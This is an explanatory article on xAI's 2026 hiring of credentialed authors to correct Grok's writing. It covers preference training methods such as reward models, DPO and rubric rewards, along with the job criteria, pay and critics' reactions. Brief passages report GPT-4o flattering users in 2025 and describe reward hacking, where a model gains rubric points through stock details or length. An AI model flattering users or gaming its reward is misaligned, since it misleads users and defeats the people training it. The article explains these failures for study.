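# xAI's recruitment of established authors to edit AI-generated writing

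## How writers' corrections are used to train a chatbot

xAI is the artificial-intelligence company of Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket maker SpaceX. Grok is its chatbot, and the name also covers the language models that produce the chatbot's answers. In January 2026 xAI began to advertise for "Writing Specialists": novelists, poets, journalists, scholars and other writers with records it could verify. They were to correct and improve text that Grok had written, or, in the words of the advertisement, xAI's *Writing Specialist*, to "label, annotate, and refine" it. A correction of this kind never reaches a reader. It becomes training data, and its worth depends a good deal on the method by which engineers turn it into a change in the model.

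### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Engineers run it over a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When the actual next token gets a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more likely. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it does not treat a question as something to answer.

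Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

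That further training is called post-training, and it shapes how a model answers. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on those answers, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of any answer, and used those scores to adjust the first model until its answers scored higher.

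The model answers covered about 13,000 requests and the rankings 33,000, a tiny amount compared with the web. Yet the contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model came to match the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their own contractors and researchers. A company that changes the judges should therefore expect a different model.

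### One edited paragraph as training data

Suppose a user asks for the opening of a short story about a woman who goes back to her late father's hardware shop. A chatbot might write this (the example is invented):

> As Mira stepped into the old hardware shop, a wave of bittersweet emotions washed over her. The familiar scent of sawdust and memories filled the air, a testament to her father's enduring legacy. It was not just a shop; it was a tapestry of moments, woven together by love, loss and the quiet passage of time. Deep down, she knew that nothing would ever be the same.

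An editor might hand back:

> Mira lifted the door over the step, the way her father used to. The shop smelled of sawdust and oil. Somebody had switched off the little fridge behind the counter with his milk still in it. She went to look for the mop before she took off her coat.

The simplest way to use the new paragraph is as a model answer. Engineers pair it with the request and fine-tune the model on it token by token, with the same arithmetic as in the prediction phase. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "door" a probability of 0.02 after "Mira lifted the", the loss is 3.9. Raising the probability to 0.10 reduces the loss to 2.3. The model becomes more likely to write like the editor, but it doesn't learn what was wrong with the draft, because this training doesn't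 use the draft.

Comments on a draft can serve some of the same purpose as rewrites. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person comments on a draft ("cut the abstractions, give her something to do"), a language model writes several revisions that try to follow the comment, and a scoring function picks the one that follows it best. Engineers then fine-tune the model on the selected revisions. A comment is quicker to write than a new paragraph, but the method only works if the model can act on it. In a simple test that involved removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model at the time succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

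The editor can also mark the faults one by one:

| Words in the draft | Fault |
|---|---|
| "a wave of bittersweet emotions washed over her" | names the feeling and gives no cause for it |
| "sawdust and memories" | joins a smell to an abstraction |
| "a testament to", "a tapestry of" | stock figures |
| "It was not just a shop; it was" | a contrast with nothing in it |
| "nothing would ever be the same" | claims importance with no event behind it |

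Labels like these show where the problem is, which a rewrite alone does not. Lambert notes that feedback on individual words gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect. What the labels cover also matters. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors give answers an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels, which covered such things as invented facts, violent content and failure to follow the instruction, but not prose.

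### Turning a preference into a score

An engineer who keeps both paragraphs, and records that the editor's is the better one, has a preference pair. Pairs are the usual food of a reward model. It takes in the request and a text and puts out a single number, r. Nobody supplies the correct number. Training only asks that the preferred text come out above the other, according to a rule that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

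P(edit preferred) = sigmoid(r_edit − r_draft), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln P(edit preferred)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the edit a score of 1.2 and the draft 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the probability, which is the sigmoid of the gap, is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would push the edit's score up relative to the draft's much harder. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same request.

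Next the chatbot's own model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the high-scoring kinds of answer likelier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this stage as a sum with a penalty in it:

average score − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can start to produce kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

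Rafailov and colleagues then showed that engineers can skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the best possible solution to the penalised goal has a known form: the new probability of a text equals its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turn that equation around and the reward equals β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both texts in a pair answer the same request, so that awkward term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry rule:

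loss = −ln sigmoid( β ln(p_new(edit) / p_old(edit)) − β ln(p_new(draft) / p_old(draft)) )

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. p_old is the model before training and p_new is the model under training. At the start the two are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the edit 20 times more likely and the draft five times less likely. With β at 0.1, the expression inside the sigmoid is then 0.46, the probability is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. Pairs in which the model still ranks the draft above the edit get more weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could become incoherent. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, but the method spread widely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with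 simpler and more stable training.

An editor's pair doesn't quite fit the standard method, in which the model writes both texts and a person only picks one. Here the editor wrote the preferred text, and the model might rarely have produced it on its own. Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the preferred texts before running DPO when the preference data comes from outside the starting model. The edited paragraph would then be used twice, first as an example to imitate and then as half of a pair.

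The pair has a single label for the whole paragraph, so it doesn't show which changes made the edit better. The edit is presumably better because of the fridge and the mop, but it is also 18 words shorter. If an editor's versions are nearly always shorter, a reward model can predict the labels quite accurately from word count alone.

### Checklists for work with no right answer

Reinforcement learning has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but no such check exists for the opening of a story. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of this kind as having no automatic test of overall quality, several requirements to meet at once, and many different good answers. Researchers have lately put much effort into rubrics, which are checklists that break the overall judgment into smaller ones a grader can make. The survey *From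 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two main uses of rubrics, supplementing rewards where a correct answer exists and extending reinforcement learning to tasks like story writing, and treats the second as harder.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the items on a checklist into essential, important, optional and pitfall. In the version of its instructions that Lambert reprints, positive items carry weights from 1 to 5 and pitfalls −1 or −2. An editor's view of the hardware-shop story might come out like this:

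| Item | Weight | Draft | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: puts the woman in her father's shop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Important: shows the loss through an object or an action | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Important: has a detail particular to this shop | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Optional: stays under 80 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitfall: leans on a stock figure such as "tapestry" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 13 |

Dividing by the maximum of 13 gives rewards of 0.31 and 1.00. Unlike the pair, the checklist can be used to score texts that no editor has seen, including a thousand more attempts at the same story, which makes it attractive to a company with limited editing time.

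A model trained against this table could learn to mention a fridge and a mop in every answer to raise its score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that reducing a rubric to one score per answer leaves room for such gaming and limits how finely the score can separate good answers. It proposes comparing answers two at a time instead, under criteria that adapt to the pair. A checklist item also stops helping once every answer gets the same mark on it, as happens with the pitfall item when the model no longer writes "tapestry". Tian and colleagues designed their method to address this problem by revising the criteria during training, and they report gains on writing tests as well as others.

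Who writes the checklist is an open question, and it matters to authors looking for work. Lambert describes the common practice as largely automatic, with a language model drafting the items for each request and a language model doing the grading. *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies rubric rewards to open-ended writing, also uses a dedicated model, RubricGen-4B, to supply the rubrics when the system is in use. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, instead use feedback from subject experts.

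### Why a company might pay for experts

All of these methods reproduce the taste of whoever supplies the judgments, including their bad habits. Lambert notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with or flatter the user, long answers, and certain kinds of formatting, and that they sometimes decide largely on the opening words. Reinforcement learning can then magnify a slight preference, because the chatbot keeps earning reward for going further in the same direction. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chatbot against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer showed up on the other.

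In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lambert cites a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and got warm encouragement. The clicks were probably not the only cause. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. According to Futurism, OpenAI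 had also ignored its expert testers' reports about the model's behaviour.

Blandness is a less obvious failure, and the reward formula suggests how it could arise. If 90 of 100 raters prefer the edited paragraph, the score gap that best fits their votes is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If only 55 prefer it, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Milk in a dead fridge might split casual readers that way, since some will find it vivid and others will wonder why it is there. But nearly all of them will mark down a paragraph that is rude or confusing. Training then mainly teaches the chatbot to avoid such faults, and the weak preference for better prose can easily be outweighed by raters' liking for length. This argument rests on arithmetic, not an experiment, though Ouyang and colleagues did find that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to simple questions.

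A company that hires professional writers assumes that they agree with one another about prose more than casual raters do, and that they can name what is wrong with it. That assumption may not hold for every kind of text. Ouyang and colleagues selected their main contractors with a screening test, and those contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group hired without the test agreed about 77% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. But both groups were judging general helpfulness, for which the company mostly wants to know the average customer's opinion, and that is different from judging whether a sonnet scans.

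Experts also compete with AI. Lambert thinks AI has largely overtaken people at writing model answers, since strong models now write better ones than most human writers can supply in quantity. The comparison is more mixed for preferences, and leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgments are consistent but biased in ways that spread through everything it grades. One known bias is that models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. That looks like a serious handicap here, because a model that writes phrases like "a tapestry of moments" is poorly suited to getting rid of them. Human judgment is expensive, however. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never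 makes it into a finished model.

### What xAI discloses

xAI does not disclose in its posting which of these methods it uses. xAI asks for "high-quality curated data", and the duties it lists could yield model answers, preference pairs, labelled faults or checklists. A later version, on the company's job board in November 2026, is no more specific. Its title is SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor, Writing*; "AI tutor" is the company's term for a person it pays to label, correct or write training material, and SpaceXSI is the new name that Musk announced in October, as Chu reports in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

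xAI used reinforcement learning to shape the style and personality of Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, two months before the first advertisement. Advanced reasoning models acted as the reward models, which score the chatbot's responses. Writers could still supply examples for those models, set the standards they apply, or check their scores, but xAI does not describe any such role. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for one version of the model, lists "user/contractor data" among the sources of its general pre-training text. An editor's paragraph might therefore bypass the methods described above and simply be added to the web pages from which the model learns to predict the next word.

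## The xAI job posting and how it was received

Editing was only part of the job. xAI wanted people to "evaluate, refine, and create elite-level writing", and it listed five duties. Writing Specialists would label, annotate and refine Grok's text; supply "curated data" from their own field, which could mean new writing as well as corrected drafts; design tasks with engineers; help improve the annotation software; and "pivot as needed" to other work, some of it unrelated to writing.

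Designing the tasks may matter as much as the editing. Reinforcement learning improves a model mainly at the kinds of request it is trained on, so someone has to think of requests worth training on and know what a good answer would look like. For example, a game writer would probably think to ask for a conversation that still makes sense after the player has killed one of the speakers, which an engineer might overlook.

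### What applicants had to prove

Applicants had to qualify in at least one of twelve specialties, with evidence that xAI could check, such as web links, ISBNs or award websites. xAI would reject applicants who relied on claims it could not verify or on work under a non-disclosure agreement, and would bar them from applying to the company again.

This rule excludes most ghostwriters, who typically sign away the right to name the books they wrote. It can also exclude very good copywriters. xAI asked them for a public portfolio with measured results, giving the example of a 30% rise in conversions (the share of readers who go on to buy or sign up), but clients often treat such figures as confidential.

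The posting's strict requirements have a practical use. Anyone can now use a chatbot to produce a polished writing sample, so a sample is weak evidence of an applicant's ability. A novel published in 2015, before such chatbots existed, is much better evidence, and a recruiter can quickly look it up.

But nearly all of this evidence concerns writing, while the first duty listed is editing. xAI asked in general terms for editorial skill and the ability to critique AI text, but it had no specialty for editors and mentioned editing as past work only in its web-writing requirements. Someone who had edited prize-winning novels for twenty years but written none could not have qualified in fiction. Many good novelists are also poor editors of other people's prose. xAI was either using authorship as a rough proxy for editing ability or relying on later tests that it did not describe.

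### Fiction, film, scholarship and poetry

Writers of prose fiction had to meet at least two of five criteria:

1. contracts for novels with major houses, such as the Big Five, the largest American trade publishers
2. novel sales above 50,000 copies, not counting free giveaways
3. ten or more short stories in major outlets, such as *The New Yorker* or the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*
4. recognition from a major award, for example as a finalist for a Hugo or a Nebula, which are science-fiction and fantasy prizes
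5. critical acclaim, such as starred reviews in *Kirkus* or *Publishers Weekly*, or a feature in *Library Journal* or the *New York Times Book Review*

Applicants therefore did not need a bestseller. A novelist with Big Five contracts and good trade reviews would qualify even if the books had sold only 4,000 copies. So would a short-story writer with ten stories in the right magazines, a Nebula nomination and no novel. Odisha Bytes' *Elon Musk’s xAI Hiring Writing Specialists To Train Grok AI chatbot*, from an Indian news site, made the opposite mistake by reporting that either a major deal or 50,000 sales was enough alone.

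Screenwriters came under the same specialty but had to meet only one of three criteria. The first was "written by" or "screenplay by" credits on at least two produced feature films from major studios, networks or streaming platforms. The second was writing credits on ten half-hour or hour-long episodes that had run on broadcast or cable television, or had drawn a total of 10 million views on services like YouTube. The third was a nomination, a win or a finalist's place in a major screenwriting award, and xAI named the Academy Awards, the Emmys, the Writers Guild of America awards and the Nicholl Fellowship. The Nicholl is a competition for screenwriters at the start of their careers, so a finalist could qualify without a produced film.

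The academic specialty is the source of the idea that xAI wanted noted scholars. Applicants had to meet all four of its criteria:

1. at least five years of academic writing, with extensive experience of peer-reviewed articles, theses or scholarly books
2. articles in top journals, books from reputable presses, more than 500 citations on Google Scholar, or an h-index of 10 or higher
3. a public portfolio that shows rigorous argument, command of citation styles and original work
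4. a PhD in a relevant field

An h-index of 10 means that a scholar has ten publications with at least ten citations each. Applicants could meet the second criterion without either that figure or the 500 citations, so a historian with a doctorate and one book from a university press could qualify with hardly any citations. xAI preferred but did not require postdoctoral posts or fellowships such as the Fulbright.

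xAI set its strictest requirements for poets. They needed an advanced degree in creative writing, literature or a related subject, a history of awards, fellowships or residencies, and publications that showed mastery of many traditional forms, "from haiku to sonnet to villanelle". They also needed at least one of these: a collection from a major press, poems in an outlet like *Poetry* magazine, an award like the National Book Award for Poetry, or a fellowship from the Guggenheim Foundation or the National Endowment for the Arts. A note asked poets whose published work is "primarily free verse", meaning verse without regular metre or rhyme, not to apply. xAI said the job needs "a deep understanding of classical forms and poetic techniques".

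Most poets who win American fellowships today probably write mainly free verse, so few people can have met all of these conditions. Excluding free verse makes more sense from an engineer's point of view. A villanelle has nineteen lines, two of which repeat at fixed places, so a grader can mark a missing refrain as an error but can't do the same with a line break in free verse. People who ask a chatbot for a birthday poem probably also expect it to rhyme. However, xAI gave neither reason.

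In the other nine specialties applicants also had to meet every criterion. The main ones were these:

| Specialty | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Game writing | Five years' professional work; credits in notable games; a portfolio with branching stories |
| Technical writing | Five years; a professional certificate; a degree; a portfolio of effective manuals or guides |
| Nonfiction | Five years; three or more successful books; awards, funding or membership of a writers' body |
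| Journalism | Five years; a degree; bylines in major outlets such as the BBC |
| Copywriting | Five years; a degree; campaigns with measured results |
| Web writing | Five years; a degree; certificates in marketing tools; proven gains in search traffic |
| Grant writing | Five years; a degree; over $1 million raised; at least half of applications successful |
| Legal writing | A law degree; five years of practice or teaching; a public portfolio |
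| Medical writing | A master's degree in life sciences; five years; two peer-reviewed publications |

Novelists and poets got most of the attention, but the list consists mainly of writing that businesses and institutions buy. A chatbot company has obvious customers for good grant applications and clear manuals.

### How the posting changed

The earliest known copy of the posting, xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), is dated 7 January and has the full title "AI Tutor - Writing Specialist". On 8 January, xAI posted a related advertisement for people to judge style and taste, *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), which supports the view that recruitment began that week.

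The January text has no criteria for screenwriters, but Odisha Bytes had described some by 1 February, so xAI must have added them within about four weeks. Pay still started at $40 an hour.

xAI later raised the bottom rate to $45, kept the top rate at $125, and changed the terms of employment. Its listing on a legal-technology job board had the new bottom rate and was due to expire on 9 June, so the increase probably came in the spring or earlier.

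The terms changed more than the pay. In January xAI expected staff to work from 9:00 to 5:30, on Pacific time during two weeks of training and in their own time zone afterwards. It offered no benefits for part-time roles. *xAI is hiring 'Writing Specialists', offering $125/hour*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, described the job as part-time and without benefits, although those hours make a full working day. The later text allowed xAI to offer the work as a full-time, part-time or contract position. Eligible US posts came with health insurance, a retirement plan and paid sick leave. Contractors could set their own hours, and xAI expected most projects to need about ten hours a week, with no fixed commitment.

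The job's closing date is less clear. A copy from early June still invited applications, at about the time that Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported a pause in hiring specialists to train Grok. A copy from late August has a notice that xAI no longer accepted applications. The two copies suggest that the job closed during the summer, but the August copy contains the January text, without screenwriters and with the $40 rate, so the notice may only mean that xAI had withdrawn the first version. By November the company was advertising for writers again under a new title. A companion advertisement for humanities scholars, SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor*, described the work as "scholarly judgment, not creative writing".

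### What the pay was worth

Someone working 40 hours a week for a year (2,080 hours) would earn $83,200 at $40 an hour, $93,600 at the later minimum of $45, and $260,000 at $125. A contractor working ten hours a week at $45 would earn $23,400 a year and, in the United States, would also owe the employer's share of payroll tax.

xAI said that the rate would depend on specialty, experience, location and other factors, but it did not publish a scale. It may have meant $125 for lawyers and $40 for poets. The press chose whichever end suited the story: the Daily Star put $125 in its headline, while critics of the job mostly quoted $40.

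Even the lowest rate, $40 an hour, compares well with what most authors earn. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, found that full-time authors had a median income of $10,000 from their books in 2022, and $20,000 including other author-related work. In June 2026 the Guild still referred to this as its last income survey. At $40 an hour, a Writing Specialist would earn $20,000 in 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. A contractor working ten hours a week would pass that figure within a year and have most of the week left for their own writing.

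The Guild estimates that authors' incomes have fallen roughly 42% since 2009, and it thinks one cause is that readers buy fewer of the books they read. In a survey it sponsored, regular readers had bought only 19% of their previous month's print books and e-books new, and another 29% had come from libraries.

Breed, in *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says*, summarises a newer survey of 1,346 self-published authors by Written Word Media, a book-marketing company. It found that 44% earned $100 a month or less, which a Writing Specialist would make in two and a half hours, and 8% earned more than $10,000 a month, equal to a full-time wage of about $58 an hour. Breed warns that respondents chose to take part and that the figures exclude their expenses. An author with $10,000 in monthly sales and a large advertising bill could be worse off than a Writing Specialist on $40 an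 hour.

*Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000* (Novak and byers, 2026) reports data from the National Writers Union. Nearly flat rates over a quarter of a century amount to a steep pay cut after inflation.

These comparisons make the job look somewhat more attractive than it was, because xAI was not recruiting the median author. A novelist with Big Five contracts and a Hugo nomination probably earns well above $20,000, and some of the screenwriters who qualified would have taken a large pay cut. The money would have appealed most to writers with excellent reviews and poor sales. There must be many of them, and they could qualify under the fiction criteria.

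The cost to xAI was small by industry standards. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at $500,000, which would pay six Writing Specialists for a year at the lowest rate, or almost two at the highest.

### The mockery and the replacement argument

The posting spread online largely as a joke. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* described the job as "babysitting the word-vomit of a plagiarism machine" for forty dollars an hour. It mocked the note about free verse by imagining xAI's rejection of Walt Whitman. (Whitman left school at about eleven, so he would have failed on the advanced degree too.)

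Alongside the jokes, The A.V. Club suggests that people trying to make human expertise unnecessary cannot recognise it themselves, so they ask for every credential they can think of. This is partly unfair to the engineers, because checking an ISBN is a sensible precaution when applicants can fake a writing sample. But it fits the odd fact that xAI asked for much more evidence of prestige than of editing.

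Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* accepts that looking for experienced people makes some sense, but calls the offer "pretty insulting" because xAI was asking talented writers to train the tool that is supposed to replace them for as little as $40 an hour. Other critics repeated versions of this complaint. xAI did not describe its aim as replacing writers, but it listed "commitment to developing AI that produces expert-level writing" among the qualifications.

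This complaint is stronger for some kinds of writing than for others. A company that needs a landing page will use whatever is cheap and good enough, and if a skilled copywriter helps Grok reach that standard, other copywriters will lose work. Novelists have more protection, because many readers follow particular authors. They can still lose income to AI text that is much worse than theirs. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports on a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half written by AI, and says that these books are reducing human authors' pay. This happened without Hugo finalists editing the AI's writing, which counts against the idea that writers can protect themselves by refusing to edit, though better AI books could presumably take more of the market than bad ones do.

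A single writer's refusal would also achieve little. xAI could hire the next applicant or accept a slightly worse model, and the writer would give up $83,200 or more. If nearly everyone who qualified refused, xAI would have a real problem, since so few people met its criteria for fiction and poetry. But each writer who accepts gets all of the pay and bears only a small part of the harm to the profession. Unions and guilds exist partly to address this problem. Other professions were in the same position. By March xAI was also recruiting bankers and traders to teach Grok finance, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026).

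A better objection to the pay is that it ends when the work does. xAI offered an hourly rate and mentioned no royalty or credit. Ghostwriters often accept similar terms, but their clients get one book, while xAI can train many models on the same corrections. A writer whose edits proved unusually useful would get nothing more for them. Whether $125 an hour is generous therefore depends on how much a good correction improves Grok, and xAI has not published the information needed to work that out.

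Some writers would have refused because of Grok's record, regardless of pay or the risk of being replaced. Gizmodo noted that Grok had spread white supremacist conspiracy theories about South Africa and praised Hitler. Users had also been making fake nude images of women and girls with it, and countries including Indonesia and the Philippines had banned it. Authors whose income depends on their reputation have good reason to avoid being associated with such a product.

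The case for the job is that it paid better than most writing does, and that the later contract terms would suit someone with a book to finish. xAI also needed expert judgment if it wanted Grok to write better, since casual raters may barely favour better prose. Grok will keep producing text for large numbers of people whether or not novelists help, and those people are better off if somebody competent has corrected its writing.

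No hire is publicly known, and no writers' guild or applicant is known to have commented on the posting. xAI does not appear to have answered its critics. So nobody outside the company can say whether writers who met the criteria applied, or whether xAI relaxed the criteria when making offers.

### The overlap with the Korean dispute

While the posting was circulating, South Koreans were arguing about publishers that use AI to produce books in bulk, including one that published about 9,000 titles in 2025. Dawn's *It took me an hour to write a book with AI* (2026), which first ran in The Korea Herald, appeared on 12 February, and The Korea Times' *1 year, 1 publisher, 9,000 books* (2026) followed on 26 February. Neither article mentions xAI. No known Korean report discusses the posting together with the dispute, and there is no evidence that the two were connected beyond their timing.

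The advertisement reached at least one job site with a Korean-language interface. The site carried the later version of xAI's text, with tags listing the programming tools SQL, PyTorch and TensorFlow as required skills. The page had one recorded view and no clicks on the application button.

Korean publishers were discussing what editing can do for AI text. Choi Ah-young, who runs the independent publisher Calm Down Library, told The Korea Herald that editors send some AI-assisted manuscripts back for revision, but that others are beyond repair because the author lacked the ability to write the book. Seo Jin, whose company Snowfox Publishing brought out Korea's first book made with ChatGPT, was more hopeful. She expects the flood of poor books to make readers choosier, leaving room for publishers who edit well. Her editors use AI to proofread and find repetition, which she says supports their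 work without replacing it. Snowfox pays for editing on every book, whereas xAI hoped to pay for it once and have Grok apply it to everything it writes.

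## xAI's training staff before and after the posting

xAI was already paying hundreds of people to train Grok when it advertised for novelists. In February 2025 it had more than 900 AI tutors and planned to hire thousands more. By September the team had grown to about 1,500 and, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* notes, was the largest in the company.

### From generalists to specialists

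On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI emailed its tutors to say it was cutting back on generalists, who worked across many subjects. At least 500 people lost their jobs. Business Insider reported the news after seeing the messages, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that xAI promised to pay the dismissed tutors until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but immediately cut off their access to its systems. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the remaining team at about 1,000, still slightly more than in February.

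When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post on X about its hiring. The company planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was already looking for people who knew medicine or finance. It did not say how many specialists it had, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to the plan.

The change makes sense if Grok no longer made many mistakes that a layperson could spot. Someone with no medical training can tell that an answer about chest pain is garbled, but not that it recommends the wrong drug. The need for specialists is less obvious with prose, since anyone can read a story and say whether they liked it.

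Outlook Business reported that tutors took skills tests around the time of the cuts, so xAI had some experience judging people by their work before it asked writers for credentials.

### What the other tutors were to teach

In October 2025, xAI sought "video game tutors" to help Grok produce games that people could play and enjoy. They were the first creative specialists the company is known to have sought. According to *Elon Musk's xAI seeks 'video game tutors' to train Grok chatbot* (Panchutantra, 2025), tutors would annotate examples, assemble datasets and assess Grok's attempts for creativity, technical performance and the player's experience. Storytelling was one of the subjects. Experience of playtesting or working with a small studio could be enough to qualify. xAI later set a much higher bar for game writers who applied as Writing Specialists.

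The job most similar to the writing role was a tutor for "style, taste and aesthetics", which xAI advertised alongside it in January 2026. The tutor would rank and rewrite Grok's answers, remove clichés and corporate language, and teach it when to be brief and when to use a flourish. Applicants needed professional experience of academic editing or copywriting, and published fiction, essays or criticism were only a bonus. An experienced editor who had published no books, and so didn't qualify for the writing job, could therefore apply for this one. Its minimum rate was $10 an hour higher than a Writing Specialist's, and its maximum was $55 an hour lower.

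xAI asked for "immediate recognition of 'cheap' vs. 'expensive' prose" and wanted the tutor to eliminate "low-status signaling", a phrase it did not explain. Both instructions require judgments about social class as much as about writing. A tutor who applied them strictly might remove slang and dialect that a good novelist would want to keep.

| Tutor job | Advertised | Hourly pay | What Grok was to learn |
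|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | October 2025 | $45–100 | Game mechanics, design and storytelling |
| Writing Specialist | January 2026 | $40–125 | A dozen kinds of professional writing |
| Style, taste and aesthetics | January 2026 | $50–70 | Concise and distinctive prose in every answer |
| Chinese | June 2026 | from $35 | Spoken Chinese |
| Humanities | September 2026 | $35–75 | Sound argument and careful use of sources |

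xAI was recruiting well beyond these fields. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) lists accountants, finance experts, scientists and even comedians, whose job was to make Grok funnier. The novelists were a small part of a general attempt to buy expertise, although the top rate for writers was the highest in the table.

### New owners, new names and a hiring pause

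SpaceX bought xAI at the start of February 2026, while the advertisement for writers was still circulating. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. SpaceX went public in June and raised about $75 billion. By July its AI business was using the name SpaceXAI, as in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and in October Musk changed the name to SpaceXSI, with SI short for "Super Intelligence". Journalists and job boards often kept the old name.

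xAI remained unstable under its new owner. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) links the announcement to a run of senior departures, including that of Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who had overseen image generation. Early that month xAI also laid off more people, both on the training staff and elsewhere. Jack Schwaiger, who oversaw training in medicine, law and science, left in April, and Jeffrey Weichsel, who led the finance work, also left, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*. A novelist who started in February would have seen the company change owners almost immediately and colleagues laid off within weeks.

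On 3 June Bloomberg reported that xAI had paused hiring specialists, and suggested that the company might be changing how it develops its models. DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a personnel department that could not keep up with the candidates, and calls it temporary. The item is weak evidence because an AI model wrote it, but later events fit its explanation fairly well. Within days Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, found a new advertisement for Chinese-language tutors to improve Grok's speech. Either the pause had exceptions or it was very short.

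The following Monday, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service Starlink, replaced Diego Pasini as head of xAI's human data team, which includes the tutors. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes Pasini as college-aged. According to the internal note announcing the change, the team had hundreds of experts. xAI may well have recruited many specialists by then, but it had evidently not hired the thousands of tutors it had planned for in early 2025.

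On 4 September xAI advertised for humanities scholars. It must have edited the advertisement later, because the text uses the name SpaceXSI. The work is a kind of fact-checking. Scholars look for anachronisms, misused sources, hidden assumptions and claims that go beyond the evidence, and they write model answers that separate settled points from disputed ones. Poetry and literature are among the eligible fields, though xAI rules out creative writing. It prefers applicants with a doctorate but, unlike in the writing job, does not require one.

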